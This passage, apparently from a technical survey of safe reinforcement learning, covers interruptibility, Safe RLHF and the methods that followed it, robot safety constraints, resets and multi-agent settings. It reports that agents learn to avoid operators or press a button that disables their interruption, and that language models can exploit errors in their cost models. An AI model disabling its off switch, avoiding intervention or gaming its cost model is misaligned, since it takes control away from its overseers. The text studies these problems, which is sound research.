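Interventions can also teach an agent to avoid the person who makes them. Suppose a cart can take a short aisle, which earns 10, or a long one, which earns 7. On half of its trips down the short aisle, an operator makes it turn back, and it earns nothing. The short aisle then earns an average of 5, so the cart learns to take the long one.

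Sarsa's estimate for the short aisle includes the action the operator forces on the cart, so it averages 10 and 0 to get 5. The cart therefore learns to take the long aisle, which avoids the operator. Q-learning's target uses the best action available halfway down the aisle, which is to drive on, so its estimate stays at 10. The operator's commands don't affect this estimate, just as random moves didn't in the cliff walk, so the operator can interrupt without changing what the cart learns to prefer.

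Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved a general version of this in 2016. Under their conditions, Q-learning converges to the same behaviour as if nobody had interrupted. Sarsa does not, but a small change fixes this by computing its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. With this change, the estimate for the short aisle in the example returns to 10 once the policy has learned to drive on.

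The result holds only if the problem has finitely many states and actions, and if interruptions can replace the agent's action but not change what any action does. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, so the operator can interrupt more and more often but must leave enough room for exploration. The result applies only in the limit of endless learning. It doesn't guarantee how the agent behaves before then, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

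Designers sometimes want an agent to learn from interruptions rather than be indifferent to them. If the operator turns the cart back because people are working in the aisle, the cart should learn to stay out, and RLIF and GAINS use penalties to teach this. But a penalty encourages any way of avoiding interventions, including ways that go unnoticed. An agent that can reach its own off switch could disable it, whereas a robot arm that cannot affect its operator's controls has few such options.

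### The off-switch task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of how an agent responds to interruption. The agent must cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where it has a 50% chance of being held in place until the episode ends. It can press a button to disable this mechanism, but reaching the button makes the route longer. The reward is −1 for each step and 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

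Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the route through the button takes 13. The direct route earns 43 if nothing stops the agent and −100 if something does, an average of −28.5. Pressing the button earns 37 every time. But the designers want the agent to leave the button alone, so they score it with a hidden performance measure that counts only episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores 43 on that measure, and the button route scores 37.

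Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN, and the on-policy A2C. The off-switch task is one of four in which the reward leaves out something the designers care about. On these tasks, both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well with some tuning, but performed poorly by the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm has anything to make it indifferent to interruptions.

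Off-policy learning does not protect Rainbow here, because the task breaks a condition of Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 result. The interruption makes every move fail instead of replacing the agent's move with another one, so the replay buffer correctly records that moving forward in the corridor often leaves the agent where it is. Q-learning learns what an action did regardless of who chose it. To benefit from the 2016 result, an operator therefore has to override the agent's commands and record the commands that the machine carried out.

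## How do human judgements set safety limits for language models?

The people who help train a language model usually judge text that it has already written. They label a batch of responses, a program trains the model on the labels, and the cycle repeats. Nobody overrides the model's actions the way an operator can pull a robot arm away from danger. There is little need to, because a harmful response during training reaches only the people who label it.

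In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to write responses with a high predicted reward. People have to weigh both usefulness and harm in a single comparison, and these can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the request better, but a refusal is safer.

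### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first marked each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

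The reward model gives a score R(x, y) to response y for prompt x. Training fits the scores to the helpfulness rankings using the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If response y₁ scores 2 points more than y₂, the preference model predicts that people will prefer y₁ 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions. That is fine for a reward, but a cost limit needs a fixed zero point.

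The cost model C(x, y) therefore learns from the safe and harmful labels as well as from the rankings. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, its loss is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂)),

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the responses in the right order, and the other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

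### Three rounds of training

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

Training used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, much as PPO-Lagrangian does for robots. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model discouraged large changes. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

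Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, people labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and cost model before running PPO. From the second round on, researchers also red-teamed the latest model, searching for prompts that still produced harmful responses.

The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds. The model's Elo rating, based on direct comparisons judged by people, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, these gains mean the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

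Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more came at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less came at the expense of harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless returns to a fixed penalty.

These results are from 2023 and come from a model far weaker than those of 2026, but later work still uses Safe RLHF as a baseline. The dataset paper *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) confirmed that separate labels and a cost model work better than a single preference.

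### One action or hundreds

A response can count as a single action. The prompt is then the state, the episode ends after one step, and the cost limit applies to the average response. Alternatively, each token (a word or part of a word) can count as an action, with the text so far as the state. The transitions are known exactly, because each action adds its token to the text.

Safe RLHF treats each token as a step when it runs PPO. The cost model scores only complete responses, so in a 300-token response the first 299 tokens have a cost of zero, apart from a share of the KL penalty. A cost critic therefore has to predict the final score from unfinished text. A limit on the cost of each step would be of little use, because the cost model gives no score until the last token.

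The delay matters less than it would for a robot, because a program can check a finished response before anyone sees it. Dai and colleagues recommend adding such checks. But their method covers only single exchanges, so it could miss a user who obtains dangerous instructions through a series of questions that each look harmless.

### What an average over prompts can hide

The robot costs in earlier sections were never negative, so an average of zero would have meant no harm. A learned cost can be negative, which lets very safe responses offset harmful ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

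One test used a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with this limit on average cost did not make the model safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0). The two responses then have costs of 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 breaks the limit. The average can now be zero only if every response is safe. RePO trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and penalises the cost of unsafe ones, using a weight that can rise to a maximum but never fall. In theory, no finite weight can reduce the probability of harmful responses to exactly zero, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to a starting model that sometimes gives them.

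The table shows the percentage of safe responses, first according to the cost model and then according to GPT-4. SACPO is an offline method, explained below.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44 / 24 | 42 / 22 |
| Safe RLHF | 91 / 51 | 77 / 46 |
| SACPO | 81 / 60 | 54 / 25 |
| RePO | 96 / 72 | 91 / 69 |

RePO was the safest by both measures on both models, and its average reward rose slightly while Safe RLHF's fell.

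A model's average safety score can also be high even when the model is weak on one kind of harm. For example, a model that is safe on 99% of prompts in 13 categories and on 60% in a fourteenth averages 96%. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that most preference-based methods leave models relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Its method gives each category a separate safety margin that adapts during training.

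Other proposals change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires high confidence that it does. This addresses errors from limited samples, but a model that is certain to meet the limit can still give harmful responses to a few prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the mean. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation.

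### Training offline on the same labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and no new responses. It starts from the fact that the best policy for a reward R with a KL penalty of weight β is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model. Solving for R gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses, so the policy can learn directly from the comparisons. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is −log σ(g), with

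g = β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced C-DPO, an early constrained version of DPO. SACPO, by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, applies DPO twice, for example first for helpfulness and then for safety. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) explains why this can work. With a cost, the exponent becomes (R − λC)/β, so the exponential splits into a factor for reward and a factor for cost. In theory, training for reward and then training the resulting model for safety therefore gives the same policy as training for both at once.

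Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, combine the stages and aim to exclude every harmful response. Before training, they change the comparisons as follows:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is harmful and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are harmful, the pair is dropped.

This has the same effect as giving harmful responses a reward of minus infinity. SafeDPO also subtracts a margin Δ from g when a pair contains one safe and one harmful response. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as g grows, with or without the margin, so Δ does not change the ideal policy, only how strongly training pushes towards it. When g reaches 5, the push is 0.7% of its maximum without a margin and 99% with a margin of 10. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the original objective, and Kim and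 colleagues found that a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

SafeDPO and Safe RLHF both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used about 27,000 labelled pairs. Five people judged two responses to each of 100 prompts. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, a difference too small to mean much with so few prompts. Helpfulness scores were also almost identical, at 0.499 and 0.497. The starting model gave safe responses only 43% of the time but scored 0.868 for helpfulness, partly because it answered harmful requests.

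The methods differed more on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound harmful, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO for harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

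SafeDPO refused 31 of the harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO had no failures on 200 harmful prompts, but the 95% interval for its failure rate still extends to 1.8%. Removing pairs whose preferred response was harmful raised DPO's share of safe responses only to 26.5%, so training also requires pairs in which a harmful response is rejected.

SafeDPO gave similar results on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It is much simpler than Safe RLHF and seems about as safe when both learn from the same labels. But that comparison doesn't account for the fact that on-policy training lets people label the latest model's failures and use those labels in the next round of training.

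### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Exploring unsafe actions has physical consequences, unlike generating text (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore used a Lagrange multiplier to train such a model in simulated homes.

People defined unsafe behaviour for this robot in written rules, which the simulator checked, rather than by labelling what the robot did. Touching a hot stove, for example, adds a cost of 1 at that step. Some rules cover sequences, such as hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, and these add a cost of 1 at the end of the sequence. The limit was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains the robot only to succeed at its tasks. The table gives the success rate in per cent, followed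 by the average cost per episode.

| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2 / 12.4 | 91.2 / 7.1 | 60.5 / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0 / 4.8 | 91.8 / 7.5 | 45.0 / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 / 1.9 | 92.8 / 0.4 | 63.7 / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its average success rate was about 3 percentage points higher. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robots impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. But a limit set relative to an unsafe robot can be lenient, and SafeVLA's robot still averaged about eight violations per episode on the fetching task.

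The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When trained with the same method in simple one-room scenes without deliberate hazards, the robot had a cost of 5.0 on the first task, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a physical robot for a pick-up task and report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that such training is expensive and treats safety as a soft objective. It proposes a constraint layer that works while the robot runs. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) also avoids retraining. It reranks a fixed model's possible actions by whether the task can still be completed safely after each one. This lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% in six settings of SafeVLA's benchmark, with little change in task success. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps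 the constrained training but moves it into a learned video model that predicts future safety costs.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a reachability critic, which estimates whether a robot can still avoid failure. The robot pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and focuses on recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA had 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The critic learns from scores that a vision-language model assigns using a written rubric, so people do not have to label safety costs by hand.

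### Can a model exploit its cost model?

Safe RLHF limits the harm predicted by a cost model, and training favours responses whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the cost model misses 50 of them. If training replaces every flagged response with a harmless one, the predicted rate of harm falls to zero while the true rate is 5%. Harmful responses can also score well on helpfulness, so further training may produce more of those that the cost model misses.

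The cost models in Safe RLHF classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two. Peng and colleagues scale the reward and cost terms in RePO partly to stop the language model from writing meaningless text that scores well on both.

The cost model used for training was also used to measure safety. On Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF cut the share of unsafe responses by 60% according to that cost model, but by only 31% according to GPT-4. Exploitation of the cost model may not explain this gap, because SACPO had a similar one (21% against 4%) and uses DPO, which does not optimise a cost model's scores. GPT-4 also judged mostly different prompts, which may account for much of the difference.

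New labels are the best reply to the objection that a language model can exploit errors in its cost model. In Safe RLHF, people labelled each new model's responses, so the next cost model could learn from those errors. People also judged the final model's responses and labelled 2.45% of them harmful, so exploitation did not cancel out the improvement in safety. Lowering the limit on average cost to −3 added some margin for error, but a limit on the average does not protect against a few severe mistakes.

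Another approach is to train without a learned score. *Suan* (2026) lists reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model, as one reason to use direct methods such as DPO. SafeDPO has no cost model to exploit during training, but it still depends on correct labels, and developers still need a way to judge the result. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 rated all of SafeDPO's responses safe, a cost model rated 97% safe, and people rated 94% of a smaller sample safe.

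SafeVLA computes costs from fixed rules, so its robot cannot exploit a cost model's prediction errors, but the robot can still cause harm that no rule covers. ShieldVLA's scores can cover harms that are hard to write as rules, but they are learned judgements, so a robot trained against them could exploit their errors.

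## Which task structures does each family support?

In most of the experiments described so far, a single agent observes everything relevant, practises one task, and starts again after each failure. Real tasks often lack one or more of these simplifications, and the families differ in which ones they require.

### Tasks without resets

A limit on expected cost per episode requires episodes that end and restart. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian estimate a policy's cost by averaging many runs from the same distribution of starting states, so the agent has to be reset after each run. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, but a person usually has to reset a real robot.

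Model-based methods often require resets too. Wendl and colleagues, for example, end each run after a certain number of steps and reset the agent. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) criticises this reliance on resets, including in ActSafe. Its algorithm, SageDynX, learns unknown dynamics in one continuous run, with proven guarantees on safety throughout the run and on the quality of the resulting policy.

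### Actions that cannot be undone

Guarantees for exploration often assume ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. An agent can then recover from any mistake eventually. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They call a policy δ-safe if

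Pr(the agent can get home after a recall at time T) ≥ δ,

where T is random and the probability also covers uncertainty about the environment.

By this definition, safety is a property of policies, not states. Suppose a cart has a 1% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses an oily patch. A policy that crosses once has a 99% chance of not getting stuck, but one that crosses 100 times has only a 37% chance, so the patch itself can't be labeled safe or unsafe.

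The agent also needs a single plan for getting home that works without knowing which model is true. If one of two exits is locked and the cart cannot tell which, there is always a way home, but the cart may pick the locked exit. Averaging the models can hide the risk of getting trapped. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a cart that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being trapped.

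Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first finds a good policy for returning home, then solves a CMDP that maximises exploration while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the chance of return above δ.

The method was tested on a simulated rover in a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Without a safety constraint, it reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy before getting stuck in a crater early on. With the constraint set at δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and at δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. The safety constraint helped exploration here, although a constraint based on the average terrain did as badly as having no constraint. The method needs a prior belief about the terrain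 and a manageable number of discrete states.

### Learning to reset

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do the task and another to return to the start. Before each action, the reset policy's critic estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the estimate is roughly the probability of returning to the start. The method uses an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, so both policies can learn from the same data. A person resets the system only after several failed reset attempts.

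In simulation, a puck-pushing robot trained with a reset policy reached the same reward as with ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. The reset policy also helped in a ball-in-cup task, where nothing was irreversible. Without resets, the agent kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, so it got no more practice at catching.

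The reset critic is a safety critic that counts being unable to get back to the start as failure. It therefore misses harm that leaves the agent able to get back, such as a cart scraping a shelf on the way. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) notes that learned-reset methods lack theoretical guarantees. An agent could instead ask a person for help in irreversible states, and *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to include such requests among the agent's actions.

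Newer results are less favourable to learned resets. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to fine-tune two pretrained robot models on 16 simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects. One model's success rate was 65% with a reset after every 80-step attempt, 37% with a reset every 320 steps, and 0% with a reset every 2,560 steps. Objects gradually drifted out of the arm's reach, after which no attempt could succeed.

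For the other model, training the policy to put objects back worked as poorly as periodic resets alone. A scripted check that forced a reset whenever an object was out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. It was also the best strategy when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. The learned reset seems to have been unable to block irreversible actions, so this comparison is not a full test of Leave No Trace. Wu and colleagues measured only success and set no cost limit. There is still little evidence about how well PPO-Lagrangian or CPO would keep to a cost limit when resets are this rare.

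### Undoing a mistake

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) use a program that undoes bad moves by returning the agent to its previous state. After each move, the program compares Q-learning's new target with the current estimate. In the experiments, it undid the move if the target was at or below three times the estimate, which was usually negative. For instance, a target of −40 triggers a rollback when the estimate is −10. The method also penalises actions after which the agent rarely returns to its previous state.

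In the cliff walk, average falls per episode dropped from 2.2 to 0.0037. Rollback accounted for all of the improvement, since the penalty alone slightly increased falls. But the program checks a move only after the environment has carried it out, so the agent apparently still steps off the cliff before rollback returns it.

In a taxi task, ordinary Q-learning made 110.2 illegal moves per episode, and the new method made 111.5 rollbacks. The agent seems to have kept making mistakes and relied on the program to undo them. Undoing mistakes is useful for an agent that edits files with saved versions, but not for one that drives a car. The tests covered only small tabular tasks.

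### New rewards and new dynamics

When a cart that has learned to deliver to one station has to deliver to another, its cost critic can become inaccurate. The new reward doesn't change which collisions an action leads to, but it produces a new policy, and most cost critics estimate the cost of taking an action and then following a particular policy. This can happen in SQRL when a critic trained on one task is used on another. Estimates that assume a fixed backup policy, like SAILR's, or the safest possible behaviour, like reachability estimates, carry over to the new reward as long as the critic is accurate in the states the new policy visits.

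Changed dynamics can invalidate all of these estimates. A cart travelling at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in 1 metre. If a heavy load halves its deceleration, it needs 2 metres. An estimate that 1.5 metres is a safe distance is then wrong, whatever the reward. An off-policy method has a further problem, because its replay buffer still holds data from the unloaded cart.

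### A teacher that chooses the safeguards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) changes the dynamics deliberately, in stages. In its method, CISR, an automatic teacher chooses among safeguards supplied by an engineer. Each safeguard moves the student to a safe state when the student gets close to danger. The teacher improves the sequence of safeguards by trying different sequences on a series of students.

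The student uses PPO with Lagrange multipliers to limit both its failures and its rescues. If the two limits add up to no more than the original failure limit, any policy that meets both is also safe without the teacher. For example, a student with at most 0.03 rescues and 0.01 failures per episode would fail at most 0.04 times per episode without the teacher.

The order of the safeguards matters. On a grid with icy lakes, moving the student back one step after an error helped it find the goal, but its performance then stopped improving because real errors have worse consequences. Sending it back to the start after every error kept it from finding the goal. After working with 30 students, the teacher found the best sequence, which moved the student back one step at first and later sent it back to the start.

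On Lunar Lander, students trained with CISR failed an average of 1.6 times during training, compared with 1,228.8 times for students trained without a teacher. Their final success rates were similar, at 88.4% and 90.1%. After the safeguards were removed, students trained with CISR failed in 10.5% of tests, slightly more than the 7.9% for those trained without a teacher. The teacher's sequence of safeguards also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network.

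### When the task keeps changing

Continual learning methods have to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two simulated running robots that lose and regain legs, and on an arm that switches between household tasks without tipping over a mug. The safety rule stays the same throughout.

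Their method, Safe EWC, adds a fixed penalty on cost to PPO's reward and uses elastic weight consolidation, which adds this term to the training loss:

Σ (k/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is a network weight's value at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how important that weight was for the earlier policy, and k sets the overall strength. Important weights therefore change less.

The table shows final reward (or success rate, for the arm), followed by the average total training cost per visit to a task.

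| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 9,181 | 89% / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 496 | 2,709 / 886 | 85% / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 831 | 2,676 / 1,010 | 12% / 55,758 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1,488 / 577 | 2,689 / 801 | 1% / 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 393 | 2,690 / 312 | 14% / 25,014 |

Safe EWC had the lowest costs on both running robots, but it rarely completed the arm's tasks. CPO usually completed them, but its costs jumped when the task changed from turning off a tap to pressing a button. They jumped again when the button task came back later, which suggests that CPO had forgotten how to avoid the mug, since the task was no longer new. Costs on the arm varied so much between runs and tasks that small differences there mean little.

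In another test, Coursey and colleagues added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results were identical to those without a cost penalty. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a more likely reason is that a recorded cost is a constant, so it has no gradient and cannot change the policy.

All of these methods were on-policy and were given information about when the task changed. The benchmark did not test off-policy methods, offline methods or strict per-step limits. Old data in a replay buffer might help an agent remember past dangers, or it might misrepresent the current dynamics. Mixing old experience into PPO's updates reduced the cheetah's reward to 505.

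### Adapting to an unknown task

Meta-learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The training tasks can be simulated, with safety required only on the new, real task. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) refine a policy this way and prove that it stays safe on the new task. They also prove that no algorithm can do this with substantially less data.

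An agent that does not know which task it faces has to judge safety from what it believes. Suppose a cart's brakes are good with probability 0.9, and a fast approach is safe only if they are. The approach is then 90% safe. Now the cart brakes gently as a test, which good brakes pass 95% of the time and worn ones 20%. If it passes, Bayes' rule raises the probability of good brakes to

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98.

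With a required safety level of 95%, the cart may approach quickly after the test but not before, even though its position and speed are the same both times.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) introduces ISDAC, which extends SAC with a safety critic. A network summarises the agent's experience so far, and the critic uses this summary, the state and the action to estimate the probability of staying safe. If the estimate is too low, a separate safety policy chooses the action.

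The experiments tested ISDAC on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one benchmark, the robot had to reach a target speed that it could infer only from its rewards, and some targets were above the limit. ISDAC had almost no violations, while a meta-learning version of SAC-Lagrangian had clearly more. But the tasks differed only in their rewards, with the same speed limit and dynamics throughout, and the robot could observe its own speed. The experiments therefore did not test the harder case in which a hidden fact, such as worn brakes, determines what is safe.

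### Hidden state

The same problem arises within a single task if the agent cannot observe something important. Suppose a cart's camera does not show what is round a corner. Nine times out of ten, the aisle is empty and turning is safe. The tenth time, someone is there and turning causes a collision half the time. A critic that receives only the camera image learns the average risk, 5%. That may be good enough for a limit on average cost, but a safety critic with a threshold of 10% would approve the turn every time, even when someone is there and the risk is 50%.

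Hidden state also weakens the case for replay, because stored transitions may no longer be valid for the current policy. If the cart used to deliver at night and now delivers during the day, the same image and action lead to more collisions than in the old data. Fresh on-policy data would at least give the right average for the current policy.

Offline data can also mislead when the person who acted saw something the dataset did not record. If drivers took the short aisle only when they saw it was empty, the aisle will look safe in the records. A policy trained on those records might use it when people are there.

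ISDAC's learned summary can give a critic the missing information, but its quality depends on the network that produces it. A shield needs a stricter approach because it is meant to guarantee safety in every case. Steven Carr and colleagues (2023) built shields that track every state the agent could be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. In simulated tasks with partial observation and rare rewards, these shields kept agents safe and could also speed up learning. But the method needs a model of which transitions are possible, and it may allow few actions when the agent could be in many different states.

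### Several agents

Two carts that are each safe alone can still collide. If each cart's shield checks only that the crossing is empty now, both can enter at once. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe learning with several agents as a young field and name such coupled constraints as one of its main difficulties.

Another problem is that agents learning simultaneously can exceed a safety limit even when each agent's change would meet it alone. Suppose two carts enter a crossing independently, each with probability 0.2, and collide if both enter. The collision rate is 0.04, below the limit of 0.06. Either cart alone could raise its probability to 0.3 and still meet the limit, since 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If both do so at once, the rate rises to 0.09.

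If the carts update one at a time, the second can take the first one's change into account and stay at 0.2. Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), by Shangding Gu and colleagues, extends CPO by updating the agents one at a time in random order, with each update accounting for those already made in that round. In theory, every round satisfies all the cost limits, but the practical version uses approximations much like CPO's. In simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by separate agents, MACPO and a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian met their cost limits with rewards comparable to those of strong unconstrained methods.

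A shield can instead check all the agents' actions together. With five moves each, two carts have 25 joint actions, but ten have almost 10 million. Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues (2021) therefore compared one central shield with several smaller ones, each monitoring the agents in one part of the environment. Both designs kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and the smaller shields scaled better to more agents.

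There is much less evidence for the other families. The experiments on safety critics and human intervention described earlier trained one agent at a time, so they do not show whether separate critics can detect a danger that arises only from a combination of actions, or how many robots one person can supervise.

### Discrete and continuous actions

Masking is easiest with a few discrete actions. For a cart that can turn left, turn right or go straight, the program needs only three checks per step. If the cart's speed is continuous, the program has to describe the whole safe range, or resample or correct the action. Dividing continuous actions into discrete settings helps only when there are few dimensions. A robot arm with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million possible actions.

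Whether actions are discrete or continuous matters most for shields and for safety critics that reject actions. DQN requires discrete actions, so masking suits it well. Lagrangian methods and CPO depend less on the type of action, because they change the policy's probabilities without listing the safe actions.

### Long horizons and rare failures

Long tasks make even small risks matter. A cart with a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a crash. Discounting can hide this. As Li and colleagues prove, ISDAC's discounted safety estimate is the probability of surviving an episode that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. For a constant risk h per step, this equals

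(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, the estimate is 91%, which looks far safer than 37%. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the estimate to 50%, but removing the discount makes learning unreliable, because an estimate of zero everywhere then also satisfies the critic's equation and repeated updates may not find the right answer.

Rare failures also provide too little data. Suppose a cart crashes on one trip in 10,000, exactly the limit allowed. A batch of 30 trips contains no crash 99.7% of the time, so PPO-Lagrangian almost always lowers the penalty weight on crashes. When a crash does occur, the batch averages at least 0.033 crashes per trip, more than 300 times the limit, and the algorithm raises the weight sharply.

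A replay buffer stores crashes, but training rarely samples them. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash and each trip takes 100 steps, the buffer holds about one crash per million transitions, and a training batch of 256 includes a crash about once every 3,900 updates. The program can replay crashes more often, but it then has to correct for the oversampling. Testing is also slow, because showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a crash.

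The usual benchmarks are a poor test of how methods handle rare failures, because a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 lets the agent see plenty of violations. Shields and reachability critics have an advantage when failures are rare because they depend less on examples of failure. A learned model helps only if it includes whatever causes the rare failures.
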